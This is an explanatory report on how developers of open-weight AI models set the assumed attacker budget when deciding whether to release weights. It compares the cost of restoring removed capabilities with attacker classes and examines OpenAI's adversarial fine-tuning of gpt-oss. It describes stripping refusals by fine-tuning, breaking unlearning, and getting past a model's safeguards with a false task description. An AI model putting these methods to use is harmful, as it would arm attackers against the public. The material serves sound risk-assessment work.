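# Choosing the attacker budget assumed in open-weight release decisions

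## What a restoration-cost threshold is and why it assumes an attacker

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and the trade outlet Forkast puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, for 2.8 trillion parameters. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "open-weight" and not "open source". A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

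Some models could help a user build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A developer that wants to publish such a model can train it to refuse those requests, filter the relevant material out of its training data, or hold back the most dangerous part of the model. A determined person might still restore the capability after any of these measures. A restoration-cost threshold is a rule under which the developer publishes the weights only if restoring the capability would cost more than an assumed attacker could spend.

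### Why the decision comes before release

In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but it does not stop a motivated person from finding a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere. Developers therefore cannot reverse an open release, though they can still open a closed model later.

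Release also removes the safeguards that the developer had placed around the model. Companies that host chatbots usually run separate filters that check prompts and answers and block the harmful ones. Those filters run on the company's servers, so anyone who runs the weights on other hardware can leave them out. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, in which the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image. Users could remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code, which took five seconds according to a Reddit tutorial. The developer also can't ban accounts or monitor usage when the model runs on someone else's hardware.

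After release, the only protections left are those the developer built into the weights, which the attacker now controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. That is a little too narrow, since the same framework treats filtering training data as one of the most durable defenses available, and anything a model never learned is also missing from every copy.

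Tampering means changing a downloaded model, usually by further training, so that it does what its developer tried to prevent. Four technical terms come up whenever researchers measure it:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in order to change its behavior or teach it something new.
- Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts at a task and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. It needs tasks and a way of grading them, where ordinary fine-tuning needs examples to copy.
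- A training step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples.
- A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Researchers count tokens to say how much text an attack used.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning access its developer sold, and argues that restricting open weights therefore misses the more basic weakness. However, a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, close an account or withdraw the service, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these.

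### What an attacker might restore

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to undo, because refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still contain the answer. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a similar finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. The examples need not cost anything either, since Tse and colleagues report that the model itself can supply them.

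Restoring knowledge is harder than switching off a refusal, provided the knowledge is really gone, because the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They attacked these models by fine-tuning them on that kind of text and tested them with questions used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps.

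Developers also use "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a model that has already learned it, but mostly hide it instead. Tse and colleagues describe attacks that broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, rapidly stopped working once they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models did not change. So a capability that a developer says it "removed" may have a restoration cost close to that of removing refusals.

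The remaining case is a component or variant that the developer never published. A developer might release most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. Casper and colleagues do not count this as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model on their own. An attacker would have to reconstruct the hidden layers or train a substitute to imitate them. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, but that nobody understands well how the cost grows with the model's size and the share withheld. A developer might instead publish a general version and withhold one that it had trained further for offensive cyber work. The attacker would then have to repeat or approximate the extra training, which may include a good deal of reinforcement learning.

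Removing refusals usually costs an attacker far less than restoring filtered knowledge or a withheld variant, because the downloaded weights already contain the capability that the refusals block. Filtered knowledge and withheld variants are missing from the download, so the attacker has to create them. Filtering can be partly bypassed without retraining if the attacker already has the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. It is unclear how much this helps an attacker, since a person who can search for the documents can also read them without the model.

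### The rule C > B

Restoration cost is the compute, data and expertise needed to bring back a capability that the developer removed, withheld or blocked. This grouping goes back at least to Henderson and colleagues, who proposed making models that raise the "compute, data, and talent required" for harmful adaptation. They distinguished between making a model need more examples to learn the harmful task and making it need more computation.

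Researchers tend to report only one of the bundle's three parts, the number of training steps, which can make an attack look more expensive than it is. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the attack ran for ten thousand steps, each covering 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. It took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of three or four dollars per chip-hour, that is a little over $100. Casper and colleagues likewise note that an attack on a model that resists thousands of steps may still take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hinder an attacker.

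These are small models, and the same number of steps costs much more on a large one. Tse and colleagues expect this risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the compute and skill needed to fine-tune the largest open-weight models. Estimating an attack's cost from its step count therefore requires pricing the steps and adding the cost of the rest of the work. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures resistance by the number of training updates an attack needs, and notes that a guarantee about compute cost must also specify the cost of any preparation before training starts.

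The attacker budget is the compute, data and expertise that a release decision assumes its adversary can spend on restoration. Write C for the restoration cost and B for the attacker budget. The restoration-cost threshold is then:

release only if C > B.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) formalizes the idea. Let f(t) be the harmfulness of the model after an attacker has trained it for t steps, and let φ be the highest level of harmfulness the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if f(t) ≤ φ for every t, and weak resistance if f(t) ≤ φ only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. The threshold C > B is a weak-resistance rule that also counts costs other than training.

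The same model can pass or fail the threshold depending on B. Suppose a developer filters a model's training data, and its testers estimate that restoring the missing knowledge would cost $3,000 for rented compute, $7,000 for assembling the texts and $10,000 for a competent engineer, so C = $20,000. The developer would publish the weights if it assumed a hobbyist with B = $1,000, because C exceeds B, but would withhold them if it assumed a funded group with B = $1 million. To pass under the second assumption, it would have to raise C above $1 million, more than fifty times the estimate.

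C also depends on the attacker. A competent engineer who already has the texts pays only the $3,000, while a group with $1 million but nobody able to run a training job may fail unless it can hire someone willing. Quoting both quantities in dollars assumes that the attacker can buy data and expertise, which is more plausible for a criminal group recruiting programmers than for a lone amateur.

Developers cannot avoid assuming an attacker by building a tamper-proof model, because current methods cannot produce one. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defense can only make the work onerous. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a protected model withstood moderate attacks but became more harmful when the simulated attacker trained for longer or changed the weights more at each step. The paper concludes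 that its method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) similarly argues that nobody can reliably interpret the result of a safety test unless the testers specify the actor they had in mind.

### What the attacker budget leaves out

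A capability threshold is the level of ability, in biology or hacking for instance, above which a developer regards a model as too dangerous to release. It corresponds to φ in the notation above, and the developer sets it separately from the attacker budget B, which does not measure how dangerous the restored model would be. Many developers think about this danger in terms of uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial of this kind in which novices with access to leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary web search.

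A release can be reasonable even when the restoration cost C is close to zero, if the restored model would add little to what people can already get. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes roughly this argument for releasing the company's Inkling models. Among other tests, the company fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst-case capabilities, and it concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Restoration cost matters when the restored model would cross the capability threshold.

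In practice the two judgments are connected, because the assumed attacker affects the measured danger as well as the measured cost. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves as released. Testers who follow that advice have to decide how much to spend on the extraction, as OpenAI did when it set a seven-figure budget for testing gpt-oss.

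The attacker budget also excludes the resources needed for the attack itself. A restored biology model produces only text. Turning that text into a weapon takes a laboratory, materials, practical skill and time, and someone who has those may be bad at machine learning. One of Zhang's hypothetical attackers is a radicalized microbiology graduate student who works alone, with access to a shared university laboratory and several months to spend, but has less than $1,000 and little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots. This student probably could not restore a filtered model, but is much better placed than most machine-learning engineers to use a copy that someone else has restored and published.

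Money can blur the distinction between restoration and the attack, because the same funds may have to cover both. Zhang separates AI skill, domain knowledge and existing infrastructure, but has a single category for finance, covering compute, laboratory access, staff and anything else an attacker might buy. A group with $1 million that must also equip a laboratory has an attacker budget, in the sense used here, of less than $1 million. The overlap is greater for cyberattacks, since restoration and the attack both run on rented computers. Even then, the attacker must pay for the tokens used in the attack after restoration is finished, and Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they could use more tokens.

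## Hobbyists, criminal groups and state programs as assumed attackers

To set the attacker budget B, a developer has to decide which attacker to assume. The three broad classes are hobbyists, funded criminal or terrorist groups, and state programs, with resources ranging from almost nothing to a billion dollars.

### RAND's five capacity levels

The most explicit scale comes from computer security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND asked how well AI companies must protect their weights from thieves, and sorted the thieves' operations into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

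| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees |
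| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The filtered model from the earlier example, with a restoration cost of $20,000, passes the threshold against OC1 and OC2 but fails against every level above them.

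RAND wrote these definitions for theft, and parts of them do not apply to tampering. RAND counts existing hacking infrastructure, inside access, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications because a thief has to get into a company's network. Someone who tampers with an open-weight model just downloads it. A company may also catch a thief during the theft, but nobody is watching a private training run, so the attacker can repeat a failed one until the money runs out.

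The required skills also differ. The operations RAND describes employ people who know information security and, at the higher levels, human intelligence and physical break-ins. Restoring filtered knowledge takes machine-learning engineers and someone who can judge the quality of the training texts. RAND defines each level to include the capacities of all those below it. That assumption is much less reliable for tampering, because a graduate student in machine learning with $1,000 might manage a restoration that a hundred experts in physical break-ins could not.

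OC4's $10 million budget works out at $100,000 per person for a year's work, so if it has to cover salaries, there may be little left for compute. A developer that borrows the figure should decide whether it covers everything or only compute. RAND warns that the full price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state can do, since a state's marginal cost is much lower because it reuses tools it has already paid for. Similarly, rental prices overstate what a training run costs anyone with an idle computing cluster.

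### Hobbyists

A hobbyist might spend between nothing and about $10,000, the ceiling of OC2. At the rental prices assumed earlier, $1,000 would pay for at least seven runs of the attack O'Brien and colleagues carried out on their small filtered models. Hobbyists would have to get their data from public sources or from the model itself. Their machine-learning skill ranges from that of people who can follow a tutorial to that of professional engineers working in their spare time.

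Most hobbyists probably want a model that does not refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how open models descend from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression, and used those links to find more than 11,000 "uncensored" models. These can produce erotic material, hate speech, violent content and malicious code. Some had over a million downloads, and one had more than 19 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users, and most of these users may have no criminal purpose, but the figures do show that removing refusals is a widespread hobby.

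Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for under $200, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about one percent. Researchers have since removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A model the size of Kimi K3 will not run on home hardware, but Hadley calls this a "logistics barrier", which disappears once someone with servers hosts a copy without refusals for others to use.

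All of this evidence concerns refusals. It does not show hobbyists restoring knowledge that a developer had filtered out, which is harder and is where their budgets might limit them.

### Criminal and terrorist groups

A funded group has perhaps $10,000 to $1 million for an operation, which runs from just above OC2 to the top of OC3. A million dollars would rent a server with eight H200 chips for about four years, so for moderate amounts of fine-tuning these groups are more likely to lack skill than compute. They know hacking or fraud but have to learn machine learning or hire someone who knows it. *Dark AI*, from the Russian security company BI.ZONE, describes forum posts seeking specialists to fine-tune uncensored models on malware source code and detailed accounts of exploits. A group that posts such an advertisement evidently has some of the data but needs an engineer to do the fine-tuning.

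The security researcher Joshua Saxe divides criminal demand into theft from individuals, through scams and common malware, and theft from organizations, through targeted ransomware. A model running on the group's own hardware appeals to both kinds of thief because no provider keeps logs. Saxe's example, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can run on eight H200s. At the same rental prices, eight H200s cost around $20,000 a month, so running the model could soon cost more than removing its refusals.

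The number of criminals who have switched to open-weight models is disputed, but in early 2026 it seemed small. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users estimating that an unrestricted local model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train. They talked about fine-tuning more than they did it. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive", and even openly malicious users preferred commercial models.

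Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, reports that criminals already run customized or jailbroken models on private machines. This account deserves less weight than the discussions Check Point quotes, because Flashpoint sells monitoring of criminal forums and argues largely that this activity has moved off the forums, where it would be hard for Flashpoint to observe. However, Check Point's period ended before GLM-5.2 came out. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, users of Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could talk the model out of its refusals, which left them little need to fine-tune it.

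Criminals also still seek access to closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes organized schemes for getting anonymous premium access to them. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* forecasts that locally run models will become the default for the more capable ransomware groups.

RAND places well-resourced terrorist organizations in OC3, alongside criminal groups. The evidence about them is thinner, and most of it concerns individuals. Hadley's organization has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which attackers or plotters used AI for operational help, but that count covers AI tools of every kind. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a more specific case, in which a member of a pro-Islamic State chat group allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about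 explosives. DW reports that researchers believe one organized group, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali, used AI to help modify drones.

These people are using existing AI tools, which is much easier than retraining a filtered model, and they may not need to do more. Hadley's group put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and two whose refusals had been removed by outsiders complied with 89 and 100 percent of them. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how the Islamic State takes up new technology, call for a sober view of the threat but single out open-source models as a problem that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook. The budget to assume for a terrorist group that wants help with explosives or planning may therefore be only what it takes to download a model.

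### State programs

A state program might have a budget anywhere from $1 million to the $1 billion of OC5. It may own large computing clusters, employ machine-learning researchers directly or through contractors, and hold data that nobody else has, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities. Its aims in cyberspace include espionage, influence and disruption. It might also want help with weapons research, though it could already employ experts with more knowledge of the subject than the model can provide.

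State-backed hackers use open models. *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Deccan Chronicle, describes the Taiwanese security company TeamT5's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. The timing does not prove that the models caused the increase, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group was using. Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, built malware that obtained its commands by querying Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

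In a more autonomous case in July 2026, suspected Chinese hackers attacked Taiwan's government with a tool assembled from two open-source agent frameworks. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Investigators could not identify the model, so it may not have been open-weight. The attackers got past its safeguards by giving it a false description of the task and did not need to retrain it.

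These operations show demand, but they give little indication of how much a state would spend to restore a capability, because the models involved were already easy to misuse. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek's cyber safeguards as very low. Attempts to misuse a well-filtered model would be a better test of what states would spend.

### A disagreement about the figures

Researchers who build tamper-resistant models have often left the attacker unspecified. For example, in *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Domenic Rosati proposed making it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model toward a forbidden domain such as weapons development, with expense measured against "the compute budget of some imagined attacker". A commenter asked which attacker Rosati was imagining, and noted that Rosati's earlier paper had tested only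 a single pass of fine-tuning over 10,000 examples, a tiny amount of training compared with what went into the original model.

The commenter suggested a budget of at least $1 million, and perhaps much more, if the worry was the open-source community removing the restraints from helpful and harmless models. If the worry was China or large terrorist groups, the commenter thought the budget should be closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, and saw no promising way to defend against that. Rosati replied that the paper assumed no particular budget, conceded that its attacks were "baby" sized, and agreed that how a defense's strength relates to the attacker's spending still needed to be worked out. Rosati still thought defenses were worthwhile against attackers who couldn't afford to train their own model.

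The commenter was right to press the point, but the two proposed budgets measure different things. The $1 million for the open-source community is far above the level of a single hobbyist on RAND's scale, so it makes sense only as the combined effort of many people who share the result. The budget for a Chinese program is a percentage of the model's training cost, so it depends on the model instead of the attacker. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1% to 10% is $1 million to $10 million, which matches RAND's OC4 level fairly well. For a model that cost $5 million, it is $50,000 to $500,000, which is less than the budget assumed for the open-source community.

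A percentage keeps the assumed spending below the price of building a replacement, so it is a reasonable guess at what an attacker would be willing to pay for restoration, but a poor guide to what China can afford. Grouping China with large terrorist organizations is also hard to defend, because RAND puts the best-funded terrorists at $1 million and leading states at ten to a thousand times as much.

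### Which class matters for which harm

The choice of attacker class also depends on which harm the developer fears. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI study behind the gpt-oss release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come instead from advanced actors who use AI to remove bottlenecks and scale up their operations.

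Models plausibly add more risk through novices in biology and through skilled teams in cybersecurity. An experienced virologist gains less from a model's biology lessons than a novice does, and there are far more novices. In cybersecurity, a beginner with a better tool may rob some more people, while a skilled but understaffed team could use it to attack many more hospitals or power companies at once.

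A developer worried about biology still can't set B at a novice's budget, because the novice, like Zhang's microbiology student, may use a copy that someone else has restored. OpenAI's threshold specifies who uses the model but not who restores it. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they simulated a well-funded expert, and they noted that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. For biology, then, the developer needs to name both the restorer and the user. In cybersecurity, one organization may well fill both roles.

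The availability of data also varies with the harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers experimenting with giving a model a public collection of more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities to make it better at finding new ones. A criminal group trying to restore a filtered hacking capability would have plenty of free material. Assembling good training texts on dangerous pathogens probably requires a specialist, even where the underlying papers are public.

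The distinction between novices and advanced actors has become less clear since OpenAI published its expectation about cybersecurity in 2025. Anthropic compared attackers using AI in two successive half-years and found that the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort. If so, some of the advanced actors a developer has to plan for would have counted as beginners a year or two ago.

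### Attackers who fit no class

A skilled attacker working alone can do professional work on a hobbyist's budget. In January 2026 Check Point exposed VoidLink, a malware framework so well engineered that its analysts first attributed it to a team working for months. Leaked planning files showed that a single developer had built it by directing an AI coding agent. The agent's plan called for 30 weeks of work by three teams, but the developer had more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. On RAND's scale, one person with a small budget is OC1 or OC2, but VoidLink looked like the work of OC3.

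VoidLink's author used a commercial coding tool to write malware, not to retrain a model. The equivalent for tampering would be a machine-learning engineer with a grievance, who already has the skill and would pay only for compute and data, or only for data if they could use an employer's chips. Developers would do better to assume that attackers at every level of funding are competent engineers, and vary only the budget.

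A state could have the staff and money of OC4 or OC5 but lack the chips to train a leading model. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group has observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of prompts to have AI analyze known software vulnerabilities. A state without frontier compute gains more from an open release than one that can train an equivalent model, so it has good reason to spend heavily on restoration. The commenter's figure of 1% to 10% of training cost fits this attacker better than it fits China.

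The hobbyist with an AI agent is the hardest attacker to classify, because the agent may supply the engineering skill whose lack kept hobbyists in the lowest class. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a May 2026 hacking session carried out by an agent running on DeepSeek. The investigators recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task. Open models have continued to improve. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the testing company Irregular had recorded for an open model.

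Other evidence suggests that attackers still need skill of their own. The operator in Unit 42's case was not a beginner, having written custom extensions for the agent. BI.ZONE found that code from uncensored models often failed to run and could not make up for a novice's lack of knowledge. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, concluded that in the first half of the year attackers who combined AI with malware were mostly improving existing methods, and that few attacks were fully autonomous. A consultant quoted by Axios thought attackers' skill with AI lagged well behind their ambitions.

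These findings all concern hacking, and restoring a model takes different knowledge. But fine-tuning is software work, much of it fairly standard, and an agent that can write malware frameworks can probably set up a training run. The effect on the threshold could be large. If, in the earlier $20,000 example, an agent did the engineer's $10,000 of work for $1,000 and halved the $7,000 cost of the texts, the total would fall to $7,500. That is within reach of a single OC2 attacker with $10,000, even though the model's safeguards and the attacker's budget had not changed.

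## OpenAI's seven-figure budget for testing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers chose what kind of attacker to assume, then simulated the attack by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

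The testers check whether the restoration cost C exceeds the attacker budget B by spending B rather than estimating C. If the model doesn't cross the capability threshold φ, they conclude that C > B, but they don't learn by how much.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues give the attacker four things:

- technical expertise, including knowledge of machine learning;
- strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning;
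- the ability to collect training data in the dangerous domain;
- a high compute budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours".

The attacker lacks the expertise and compute to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of extra post-training, which is the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text (pre-training).

A seven-figure budget is anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, or roughly RAND's OC4 level. The budget covers only computing, so engineers and data would cost extra. The figure is an example, not a record of what OpenAI spent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that the company left estimates of an attack's cost for later work.

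According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $6.3 million to $8.4 million at the three or four dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier. An attacker with $1 million could buy 12% to 16% as much computing as the original run used, a little more than the 1% to 10% that the LessWrong commenter proposed for China. An attacker with $9 million, the top of the range, could pay for the whole run, so the price of chips would not stop them from training an equivalent model. The obstacles would be the training data, the failed experiments and the know-how. This is somewhat at odds with the assumption that the attacker already has strong infrastructure and machine-learning expertise.

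The researchers were better equipped than the attacker they described. They used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement-learning methods on the system the company uses to train its reasoning models. Few groups outside the leading labs could have matched that in 2025.

### Refusals and biology

Removing the refusals took only one more stage of reinforcement learning. Afterward, the model refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and scored about as well as before on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

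For biology, the researchers also trained the model to use a web browser better and gave it a mix of public and expert-made biology data. They added material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts on that task. They then ran four main tests. On three, they compared the model's scores with those of PhD scientists, and on the fourth, a set of long-form questions, they used an approximate expert baseline.

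| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% (consensus of experts), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two baselines, one point above o3 |
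| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% (median expert 42%) | Below both baselines and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline and o3 |

The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High capability in biology. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it only on Tacit Knowledge. In the model card, which used the final release version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

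Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, so its later rise past the expert baseline partly reflects knowledge it already had. An attacker with far less than seven figures could probably have got much of the same gain, since removing refusals is cheap and the released model could already use a browser. Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores.

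### Hacking and the 367 attempts

Training barely changed the model's cybersecurity results. The researchers trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or file to find a hidden string of text. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated computer networks that the model had to attack from start to finish.

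The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reported that it scored three percentage points below o3. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks unaided. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next moves, but neither added more than four points.

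Wallace and colleagues offer some reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped little, since the model didn't browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from weak general agent skills. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agent skills, so the researchers were not surprised that more training on hacking changed little.

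A real attacker can also keep trying until something works. To estimate how far this would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α = 1, the attempts are independent. If α is smaller, later attempts mostly repeat earlier failures, and each one adds less. Setting pass@k to 75 and solving for k gives:

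k = [ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p)]^(1/α)

With their fitted values, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

This estimate is sensitive to α. If p were 0.2, an α of about 0.31 would give roughly 367 attempts, while 0.35 would give about 185 and 0.27 about 870. So 367 is better read as "hundreds" than as a precise requirement.

Hundreds of attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, as Wallace and colleagues point out, but not a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers. The cost is also small compared with the assumed budget. If each attempt used $10 of computing, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, and $1 million would pay for about 270 challenges at that rate. A 75% score may well have been within the attacker's means for offline work. This makes the flat scores less reassuring than they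 first appear, though it doesn't put the model at High capability, because a professional puzzle is still much simpler than a real operation.

### What the testers did not try

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The hacking data, for example, included many cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker).

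Their scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, were also simple. They offered little beyond a browser or a command line. Earlier research had found that models do better at hacking when the scaffold tracks progress and divides the work among several agents.

Such improvements can be very cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one H100, worth about $24 to $32 at the same rental prices. The attacker could retry tasks, rewrite the prompt, reorganize the agent's workflow or train the model on its own successes, all without outside help. This raised the score of an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The puzzles came from a high-school competition, and the model probably had more room to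 improve than gpt-oss, so the same methods might have added much less in OpenAI's test. However, OpenAI's testers tried only some of these methods, and OpenAI describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds for this reason.

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text, especially on biological weapons, and cut several broader biology datasets roughly in half. An attacker trying to restore the missing knowledge would naturally resume pre-training on the removed documents. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, which is the most important omission for setting a restoration-cost threshold. They accept that it might have achieved more than reinforcement learning, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

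They have some indirect evidence that it would not have helped much. They removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved in the same way. It scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology. The researchers therefore suggest that attackers may get no quick gains from retraining gpt-oss on biology, and Casper and colleagues cite the result as a case of filtering that didn't work.

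The comparison doesn't fully support either reading. The known difference between the two models is that one had its broad biology data halved, so their similar scores mainly show that the halving had little effect. They don't show what would happen if someone put back the narrower set of hazardous documents that the filter removed. If the filter removed little of importance, gpt-oss never had much of a data safeguard to test, but if it removed a lot, the test did not include the attack most likely to recover it.

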